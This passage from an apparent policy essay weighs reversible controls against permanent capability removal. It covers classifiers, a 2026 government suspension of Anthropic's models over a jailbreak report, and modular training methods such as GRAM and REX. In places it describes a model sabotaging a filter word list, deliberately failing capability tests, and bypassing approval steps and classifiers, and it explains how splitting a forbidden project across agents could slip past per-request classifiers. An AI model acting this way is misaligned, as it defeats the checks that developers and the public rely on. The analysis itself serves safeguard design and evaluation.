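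Removing a model's knowledge of virology would limit one kind of harm it could do after sabotaging a safeguard, but would not prevent the sabotage. To tamper with a classifier, a model needs skill in programming and perhaps in deception, but no knowledge of viruses. To prevent the tampering, the developer would have to remove general abilities that make the model useful.

A model could also undermine a removal. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to compile the word list for their filter, and a sabotaged list could let dangerous documents through. A model might also deliberately fail a virology test to hide a capability it still has. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, people should consider that the systems may have manipulated key evidence. If developers rely on models both to carry out a removal and to check it, the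 removal could be no more trustworthy than a reversible control.

### When permanence outweighs the option

In the worked example, removal was the better choice if the chance of theft was above about 0.18, assuming that removal stopped all the harm from a stolen copy. If it stops only a share r of that harm, the threshold becomes 0.18/r. Removal that stops half the harm is the better choice only if the chance of theft is above about 0.36, and removal that stops a fifth only if the chance is above about 0.89. This favours removal when the developer plans to publish the weights, but much less when the likely thief is a state that can restore the virology capability.

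The commitment argument depends on how likely the developer is to give in. Suppose it learns that the virology is dangerous, but customers persuade it to keep the capability and loosen the controls, which doubles the chance of failure in the second period from 0.1 to 0.2. If q is the chance of this, controlling the capability now and deciding later is worth 8 − 15q, ignoring the risk of theft. Removal is then better only if q is above about 0.53. A developer that only worries that it might give in should probably keep the option, while one that expects to give in should remove the capability before the pressure begins.

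The two risks add up. If the chance of theft is the original 0.1 and removal would stop all the harm from a stolen copy, deciding later is worth 3.5 − 15q, and the threshold for q falls to about 0.23. A developer with fairly good security and fairly firm managers could therefore have reason to remove the virology even if neither risk alone would justify it.

Permanent removal could also be more attractive if it persuades other developers to do the same. Removing virology knowledge from one model would then prevent harm from other developers' models too. But those developers would have to be able to check the removal, and one that secretly kept the capability could undo much of the benefit.

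The sabotage argument favours removal when the dangerous capability is narrow and the model does its work well without it. A company could reasonably leave virology out of a model that writes its security software, because that model doesn't need it. It could give a vaccine laboratory a separate model that has virology knowledge but no access to the company's systems.

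## How have reversible controls worked in practice?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strict controls on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer controls and went to a small group of vetted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of both versions. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with an extra control but the same underlying model. These events tested nearly every reversible control a company can put around a model on its own servers.

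### Layers around one model

Suppose the vaccine laboratory asks Fable 5 about a virus. Fable 5 has both refusal training and classifiers. If a classifier flags the question, the system passes it to a less capable model and tells the laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists virology among the subjects that still trigger this fallback, so the laboratory would get its answer from Claude Opus 5.

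The laboratory would have to join an access programme to use the stronger model for virology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduces the September 2026 versions of both models, describes a programme that gives vetted life scientists Mythos 5.1 with looser biology controls and the other controls unchanged. Anthropic also reviews stored conversations for patterns of misuse, and began requiring 30 days of data retention with Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company concedes that this policy has real downsides with customers, but says it lets the company study jailbreaks and stop them.

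Anthropic calls this combination defence in depth. Three layers that each missed 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if they failed independently, but real layers are unlikely to do so. Anthropic warns that skilled attackers make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and a disguise that fools the classifier may well fool the model and a human reviewer too.

The layers differ in how easily the company can lift them and in what evidence they leave behind.

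| Layer | What the company does to lift it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Retrains the model or loads another version | The refusal, in the user's conversation |
| Classifiers | Changes a threshold or retrains the classifier | A count of blocked requests, and their text if the company stores it |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Changes the rule that redirects requests | A notice to the user and an answer from the weaker model |
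| Access tiers | Approves a customer | A list of approved customers |
| Account monitoring | Changes what it stores or reviews | Stored conversations, kept for 30 days under the original Fable 5 policy |
| Suspension | Restarts the service, with official permission if the law requires it | A visible outage with a start and an end |

The company can lift every layer except refusal training without changing the main model's weights, which is how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could be the same model. Suspension is the only one of the six layers that doesn't have to distinguish good requests from bad ones, so it is the most reliable but also the most wasteful.

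A record helps lawful users only if they can see it, because they can't complain about a wrongful block they don't know about. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with restrictions on helping to develop advanced language models and did not tell users when these applied. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the restrictions to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company soon decided to make them visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

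### The suspension

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a major supplier of its computing, found a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity controls. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon took its report to administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

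The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, and would not explain the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable 5.

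The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The order did not mention a shutdown for everyone, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for all customers, Americans included.

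A company can target a suspension more narrowly when it knows who its customers are. A source close to Anthropic told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had earlier revoked a global telecom company's access to Mythos, without any threat of export controls. Anthropic could single out that customer because only customers on a list had access to Mythos. To do the same for Fable 5, it would have had to check its users' nationalities before the order came, and many people would reasonably object to showing a passport to use a chatbot.

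The list also helped Mythos 5 return sooner. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore it to organisations listed in an annex, and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, which had no such list, stayed offline for another five days.

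### The dispute over the reason

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports the government's case as made publicly by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix it or withdraw the model, but the chief executive refused. Sacks said the government then acted reluctantly and hoped to see Fable 5 back as soon as possible. The source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

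Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the same jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, defended the order to Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

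Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify the response. Fable 5 had identified some software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

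The public evidence about severity favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic. The strongest evidence is the company's comparison with other models, because outsiders could repeat it. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new controls and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the body that Kessler cited had a high opinion of controls that the government had judged inadequate.

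But the government had a better argument than the vulnerabilities themselves, because a jailbreak is also evidence about how reliable the control is. On Friday afternoon, officials knew that somebody had got past Fable 5's classifiers but could not yet know how much further the same approach would go. Anthropic distinguishes a minor jailbreak, which exposes behaviour that is probably harmless, from a universal one, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the report and the evidence to establish which kind this was, and a suspension was one way to remove the risk in the meantime.

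The recall had major drawbacks. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government had recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people over one narrow finding, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. This follows from its view that nobody can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so every model would eventually qualify for suspension if a single bypass were enough to trigger one.

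### What changed before Fable 5 returned

The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic added a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report, rather than retraining the model. When the classifier triggers, the system blocks Fable 5 from answering and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through in the rest may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure is for one known technique, so it gives little idea of how the classifier would do against a new one. It also matters how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

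1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which passes 50% at 69 attempts. Account monitoring is therefore an important partner to the classifier, because 68 blocked attempts in a row should get an account closed.

The choice of fallback model makes the new classifier's benefit harder to see. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so somebody who repeated Amazon's requests after 1 July might get much the same help from Opus 4.8. If Anthropic was right that the original finding was harmless, the classifier protected people from very little in this case, though it may still catch more serious requests of a similar kind.

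Lawful users noticed the difference. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution, wider than for any earlier model. It warned that the new classifier would block even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

It is also unclear whether the classifier persuaded the government. Lutnick's announcement referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, and Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, could not determine which changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw the order. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, among other conditions. Neither side had a written standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to suspend a model or a repair was good enough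 to restore it.

Anthropic has since proposed part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own account, weaker models could do the same thing as the June jailbreak, so it would score low on at least the first criterion. Getting a government to accept a company's scores for its own product will be the harder part. *Who may lift a safety measure* is a separate problem, but any answer would need some agreed measure of severity.

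### Tightening, then loosening

In September, Anthropic loosened the controls to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, a kind of work that had contributed to a worldwide suspension less than three months earlier. The company still redirects requests to write exploits or do several other dual-use tasks to weaker models.

This is among the best public examples of option value. If Anthropic had responded in June by training a new model without the ability to find vulnerabilities, it would have lost months, and by September it would have considered the removal a mistake. With a classifier, it could block the work in July, study the results and allow it again in September. Whether the September decision was wise is a separate question. Anthropic says its testing has not found a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but it was also under pressure from customers who disliked the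 blocks.

Access to Mythos 5, the less restricted version, has been slower to recover, and some effects of the licence requirement lasted for months after it ended. Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. However, AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only to government-approved US organisations. In September, its successor was still available only to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic discussed foreign partners with the government.

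In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI temporarily limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the government. Starting with a narrow group avoided a sudden shutdown, so nobody had to give up a tool they were already using, although everyone outside the group had to wait. For a developer that expects a dispute over safety, widening access slowly is much less disruptive than launching to the public and suspending the service three days later.

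### What restoring the service does not restore

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 less than five hours after the letter arrived, but restoring it took more than 18 days. Almost none of that delay was technical, since the weights were intact throughout and Anthropic could have restarted the service quickly if it had been allowed to.

Restoring access couldn't undo the 18 days that customers spent without the model. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before the suspension. The model had been public for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it heavily. An 18-day suspension order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would do far more damage.

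The suspension also changed what foreign governments expected. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the episode a "wake-up call". Politicians in several countries renewed their calls for AI under their own control. Restoring access on 1 July did not address their complaint that the United States could suspend access again.

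If these governments respond by funding their own models or relying on open-weight models that nobody can switch off, the suspension will have made reversible controls less useful. A developer or government that interrupts a service too readily pushes users towards systems it cannot control.

Developers may also become less willing to report problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress told reporters that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Another source told Axios that companies would instead become more obedient. The same company could react both ways, complying with every request while volunteering less information.

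### Two reversals of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update much faster, because it made the decision alone. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see the model was behaving badly. That night, as a quick partial remedy, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

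The slow part was noticing the problem, and being able to undo a change in a day is of limited use if nobody is checking for the fault. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial liked it. Some expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for excessive flattery and released it.

People had been talking to the updated model for several days before OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI acknowledges that the updated model could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The rollback could not undo any advice the model had already given. It presumably also removed improvements bundled into the update, such as better use of memory and fresher data, because it reversed the whole update.

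GPT-4o was involved in another reversal in August 2025, when OpenAI restored it to ChatGPT after users objected to its removal. On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew several older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without notice. Willison (2025) describes the quick reversal in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by 12 August it was available to all paying users by default. OpenAI had never stopped offering the model through its API, so restoring it to ChatGPT took little work.

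This was a product change rather than a safety measure, but it raised safety concerns. Just before the launch, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some of the people asking for it back had come to rely on its manner, and one wrote that GPT-5 lacked its "emotional nuance". OpenAI restored the model within a week of removing it, despite its known weakness, because customers wanted it. This supports the worry that an easily reversed measure is also easy to lobby against.

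OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. It announced the removal 15 days in advance and said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to other models (OpenAI, 2026). Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), though that could still be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The model's six-month return seems to have made the final withdrawal easier, which is some evidence that a removal with a transition period is more likely to last than an abrupt one.

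### How well do the classifiers work?

Judging a classifier requires both its detection rate, the share of harmful requests it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocks. Loosening the threshold usually lowers both, so either rate alone can be misleading.

Anthropic's published figures for Fable rarely match either definition.

| Figure | What it measures | What remains unknown |
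|---|---|---|
| Over 99% | Blocking of the one technique that Amazon reported | Detection of other techniques |
| About 0.03% | Traffic that Anthropic expected its limits on AI development to affect | How much of that traffic was harmless |
| About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks after an update in August 2026 | The rate before and after the update |
| About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, a programming tool, with Fable 5.1 | How much of the fall comes from better accuracy |

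The biology figure is the most relevant to the vaccine laboratory. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it preferred a crude classifier to delaying the whole model by weeks or months. Its staff then rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless biology, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and the company says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

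The value of an 85% reduction in wrongful blocks depends on how many there were to begin with. In an invented case, a million biology requests include 100 harmful ones. A classifier with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 99 of the harmful requests and block about 10,000 harmless ones. An 85% reduction would bring the wrongful blocks down to about 1,500. But if the same change lowered the detection rate to 95%, five harmful requests would get through instead of one.

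Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research biology. Publishing how often it triggers would be much more informative. A single percentage for each broad subject would reveal little about how to get past the classifier, though the company might worry about helping attackers.

The 60% figure combines the effects of two changes. Anthropic made the cybersecurity classifier more precise, and it also began to allow searches for vulnerabilities. Requests that Anthropic used to forbid and now permits would drop out of the count even if the classifier had not improved. Anthropic describes the result in one place as 60% fewer false positives and in another as 60% fewer interventions, which are the same only if every intervention that disappeared had been a mistake.

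Benchmark scores also give a rough measure of how much the controls reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. These are the same model under different controls, so the controls probably account for most of the five-point gap. A programmer may find that gap tolerable, but a virologist, whose whole subject is blocked, loses access to the stronger model completely unless the access programme accepts them.

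All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model. Government researchers at CAISI have also tested the controls, but the public has only Anthropic's description of their judgement, without a figure. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US and UK governments and private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's controls before the launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June. This result is more useful than any of the percentages because the testers could try new techniques. Anthropic still expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

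### Monitoring that falls behind

A company can lift or tighten a control sensibly only if it can see how people are using the model. Two developments are making that use harder to see.

Customers dislike having their data stored. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule lasted less than three months in its original form. For businesses, Anthropic is replacing it with a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud servers and still checks automatically for misuse. By default, the customer rather than Anthropic does any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

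Most businesses have good reasons for wanting this arrangement, and the automated checks may work just as well under it. But it means that the organisation where suspicious activity took place is the first to review it. If an employee of the vaccine laboratory misused the model, Anthropic would depend on the laboratory to investigate its own staff.

The models are also taking on work that is harder to follow. A classifier can easily judge a single question about a virus, but a long project may involve thousands of steps, each harmless when read alone, and several copies of the model may divide them up. Anthropic concedes that its automated audit of Mythos 5.1's behaviour gives it less visibility into very long tasks and settings with several agents. It also found in tests that the model can sometimes bypass approval steps and the classifiers that are supposed to check its actions.

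Live monitoring of customers faces the same difficulty as the pre-release testing in those findings. A classifier that reads one request at a time could end up like the control on Han and Boyle's delivery network, which kept running after it had stopped being effective. The count of blocked requests would not reveal the failure, because the requests that mattered would never have triggered the classifier. To check for this, a company could have its own testers split a forbidden project into harmless-looking pieces, give them to several agents, and see whether any part of the system detects it. It would need to repeat the test with each new model, since a result may no longer hold a few months later.

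## Can one model have capabilities that are switched on and off?

A classifier has to screen every request because the model behind it contains knowledge of virology. If the developer could confine that knowledge to one detachable part of the network, it could attach the part for a vaccine laboratory and give everyone else a model without the knowledge. The developer could restore the knowledge in moments by reattaching the part. Researchers have built models that work roughly like this, though most of them are small.

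### Choosing where a model learns

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight, so knowledge of virology spreads through the network. After each prediction, the software works backwards through the network to calculate a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the error.

Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), adds a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the update to a weight w is

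w(new) = w − η × m × g,

where g is the gradient, η is the learning rate and m is the mask. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 leaves the weight unchanged. For a virology paper, the developer might set m to 1 for a reserved group of neurons and 0 everywhere else. The whole network still runs on the paper, so the reserved neurons can build on grammar and general science that the rest has learned, but only they change.

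Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters that wrote children's stories. They added spare neurons, trained mainly those neurons on stories that mentioned forests or trees, and then deleted the neurons. A short round of fine-tuning on other stories repaired the damage from the deletion. When every forest story was labeled, data filtering, which leaves the labeled stories out of training, was the hardest method to reverse. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to write forest stories than filtering did, but it left the model worse at other stories.

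They also tried virology in a model with 700 million parameters, routing only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "influenza", to a small group of neurons. They measured prediction loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual next word. After they deleted the neurons, repaired the model and retrained it on two virology documents, its loss was still 0.18 higher than before on virology text, compared with 0.03 on ordinary web text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation barely changed the virology figure, so the neurons had learned more virology than those words alone.

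Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once training on labelled text has built virology features in the reserved neurons, those neurons also help predict unlabelled virology text. That leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so it learns less virology.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a stricter mask on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads (the units that relate tokens to one another) for biology. After they deleted the reserved part, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the level of an ordinary one. A model trained on data filtered to also exclude medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed about as much, while one treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million. The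 masked model also lost general knowledge equivalent to about 5% of the training computation.

Even with its biology part attached, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation, so a vaccine laboratory would gain little from switching the part on. Looser masking raised this figure to 70%, but the model then kept more biology after the part was deleted, equivalent to 12% of the computation rather than 1%.

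### A core and its modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get both positions right with a method called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons, known as an MLP, that transforms the activations for each token. GRAM keeps a large block as the core and adds a small module beside it for each restricted subject. The output of the layer is

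h(out) = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h(in)), summed over i = 1 to N,

where h(in) is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so m₁ is always 1.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model run and which learn. The table shows the settings for the 800-million-parameter models, using virology as the example.

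| Text in the batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text (80% of general batches) | Core | Core |
| General text (20% of general batches) | Core and one module chosen at random | Both |
| Virology (about half of virology batches) | Core and virology module | Virology module only |
| Virology (the other half) | Core and virology module | Both |

In this table, "core" includes all the weights that the modules share, such as those in the attention heads. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, describes the general weights as temporarily frozen while the model learns from virology, but at these settings they are frozen only about half the time. Letting the core learn from some virology improves the whole model but makes the separation less complete. The second row is instead meant to train the core to work with a module attached.

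To remove virology after training, the operator sets the virology module's m to 0 in every layer. This requires no further training, and setting m back to 1 restores the capability. The operator can also choose a value in between. In the 800-million-parameter models, gradually raising a module's m improved performance on its subject and had almost no effect on performance on general text. Nobody has measured how the danger changes between 0 and 1, so it isn't clear what use a developer would have for a partly enabled virology module.

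### What a compute ratio means

Roland and colleagues convert prediction loss into a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary baseline model trained on all the data. They record the baseline's loss on a subject throughout its training and fit a curve L(s), which gives the loss after s training steps. For a model M with loss ℓ(M), the compute ratio is

CR(M) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(baseline)).

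The inverse curve, L⁻¹, gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss. With the module for the story topic "A Deadline or Time Limit" switched off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.61, meaning it predicted deadline stories about as well as the baseline did 61% of the way through its training.

The removal worked better than it sounds, because a filtered model, which had never trained on deadline stories, still scored 0.65. Much of what helps a model predict such a story is ordinary English, which it can learn from other stories. The score after removal is therefore best compared with the filtered model's score rather than with zero.

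A compute ratio also reflects only how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues note that prediction loss usually tracks performance on practical tasks but may not fully capture it, so a developer would still need virologists to test the model.

### From children's stories to virology

The deadline result came from a model with 26 million parameters. Roland and colleagues used about two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. They assigned four topics to separate modules and the other 44 to the core. They compared GRAM with models trained on filtered data and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. The table gives average compute ratios.

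| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering on every measure, while fine-tuning reversed nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. One sample story began with a boy who woke to a strange whirring sound outside his home. GRAM continued it with a small glowing alien when the "Alien Encounters" module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

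The larger experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The core's training data was about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each had a module and about 40 million tokens of data. Lisp stood in for specialised code that a company might want to restrict. The core's data included general scientific papers so that learning what a paper looks like would not be credited to the modules.

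GRAM again closely matched filtering on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. With the virology module fully on, the model's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98, so the laboratory would lose very little compared with an ordinary model. This is a large improvement on the strictly masked Wikipedia model, although the two experiments used different data and model sizes.

The core may still have contained some virology, because Roland and colleagues assigned labels by dataset and so counted any page about viruses in the educational web text as general. Switching off the module removed what the specialist papers had added. How cleanly a more dangerous skill could be switched off depends on how entangled it is with ordinary biology, a problem that GRAM shares with filtering.

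GRAM's main advantage over filtering is that it needs less computation. Roland and colleagues compared five versions of the model, one with every module off and four with a single module on. Filtering needed a separate training run for each version, while GRAM produced all five in one run that used the same computation as training an ordinary model. GRAM therefore used a fifth of the computation that filtering did.

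Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 configurations, and producing them all by filtering would take 16 training runs. Turning on all four modules did not make GRAM worse at virology, even though it had never trained with all of them on at once. A developer could therefore give one customer a model with virology capabilities and another a model with both virology and cybersecurity capabilities, without planning those combinations in advance.

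### A small attack on larger models

Roland and colleagues tested whether the removed subjects would come back by fine-tuning the 800-million-parameter models on 512 passages from each subject, or about 0.5 million tokens, repeated up to 200 times. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering and much better than MaxEnt. But the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, described earlier, used about 300 million tokens, nearly 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues say their budget represents a limited attacker, and they expect partial recovery from anyone with much more data or computing power.

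The researchers then repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping only virology switched on. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and performance on the removed subjects fell further behind the baseline as models grew. Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better. Anthropic takes this to mean that the protection becomes relatively harder and more expensive to get around with scale.

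Some of that trend comes from the design of the test. The attacker always had 0.5 million tokens, while the training data grew with the model. This was about 22% of the text the smallest model would normally have seen on a removed subject, but about 0.2% for the largest. A real attacker who targeted a larger model would probably collect more data, so the test would be more informative if the attacker's data also grew with the model.

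The evidence is also weaker for the largest sizes, because Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each type at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. According to Roland and colleagues, building it into a production training system would take considerable work, and developers may not want the extra complexity.

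### When half the labels are missing

GRAM did much better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the data for a model with 400 million parameters. The filter treated unlabelled virology as general text and kept it. GRAM trained the core and all the modules on every unlabelled batch. With the modules off, GRAM's average compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Its score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

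Absorption probably explains the difference, though Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller to get a good result, so a developer might need to know roughly how bad its labels are before choosing the design.

Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish and reserved one part of it for Spanish. They then measured how much the rest, which the developer keeps, learns from unlabelled Spanish text. When 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, it learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text.

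In both experiments, labels were missing regardless of content, so the unlabelled text closely resembled the labelled text. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a dangerous method described in the vocabulary of another field, which the module may not absorb as easily. The Wikipedia experiment is better evidence on this point because its labels came from a real classifier. Shilov and colleagues' method removed biology knowledge more thoroughly than filtering did in that experiment, at the same level of general knowledge.

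### Low-rank adapters

A simpler way to make a detachable capability is to train a model without it and then add an adapter. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes a table of weights W and trains two much thinner tables, B and A. The model then uses

W + BA

in place of W. In the 800-million-parameter model, W could be a table of 1,600 by 6,400, which has about 10 million numbers. The adapters there had a rank of about 128, meaning that B was 1,600 by 128 and A was 128 by 6,400. Together they had about 1 million numbers, a tenth as many as W. Dropping BA gives back the original model exactly, as with the add-on weights that Konduru recommends.

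Roland and colleagues trained a core model on general text only and then made a separate adapter for each subject. With complete labels, the adapters did about as well as GRAM in the 800-million-parameter and scaling experiments. The developer can also add an adapter for a new subject after training the core, whereas with GRAM the developer must list the subjects before training starts.

The adapters did worse in two of the tests. Switching on several at once generally made the model worse at each subject, and with half the labels missing, the adapters scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, no better than filtering. The shape of the add-on seems to matter little. When Roland and colleagues trained LoRA adapters with GRAM's method and small MLPs with the adapters' method, the results depended on the training method. Adapters may also struggle with larger subjects, since each one here learned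 from only about 40 million tokens.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Developers have to use GRAM from the start of training, so it can't help those who already have a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called REX for models with a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of such a model has many small blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

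REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from those the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. During further training, hazardous text can change only the new experts, while general text runs without them and changes only the old ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses RMU to suppress any remaining hazardous knowledge.

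In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%. Putting only the new experts back raised it to 80.8%. The deletion didn't always account for most of the fall. In Intern-S2, removing the experts alone lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step lowered it further to 29.6%. Relying on RMU is a weakness because brief fine-tuning can undo it.

Jin and colleagues also studied later training, which Roland and colleagues list as an open question for GRAM. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions could mix separated knowledge back into the core. To test this, Jin and colleagues put the new experts back, fine-tuned the whole model on 250 million tokens of instructions, and deleted the experts again. With REX, Qwen3.5's biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for a version protected only by RMU. REX worked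 less well on Intern-S2, whose score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

This is encouraging for a developer that does its own fine-tuning before release. It is weaker evidence about what happens after release, because the new experts were in place during the fine-tuning and could absorb hazardous knowledge that was then removed with them. The public version lacks these experts, so anything it relearns will stay in its weights. The fine-tuning instructions also excluded life-science material, which an attacker would include.

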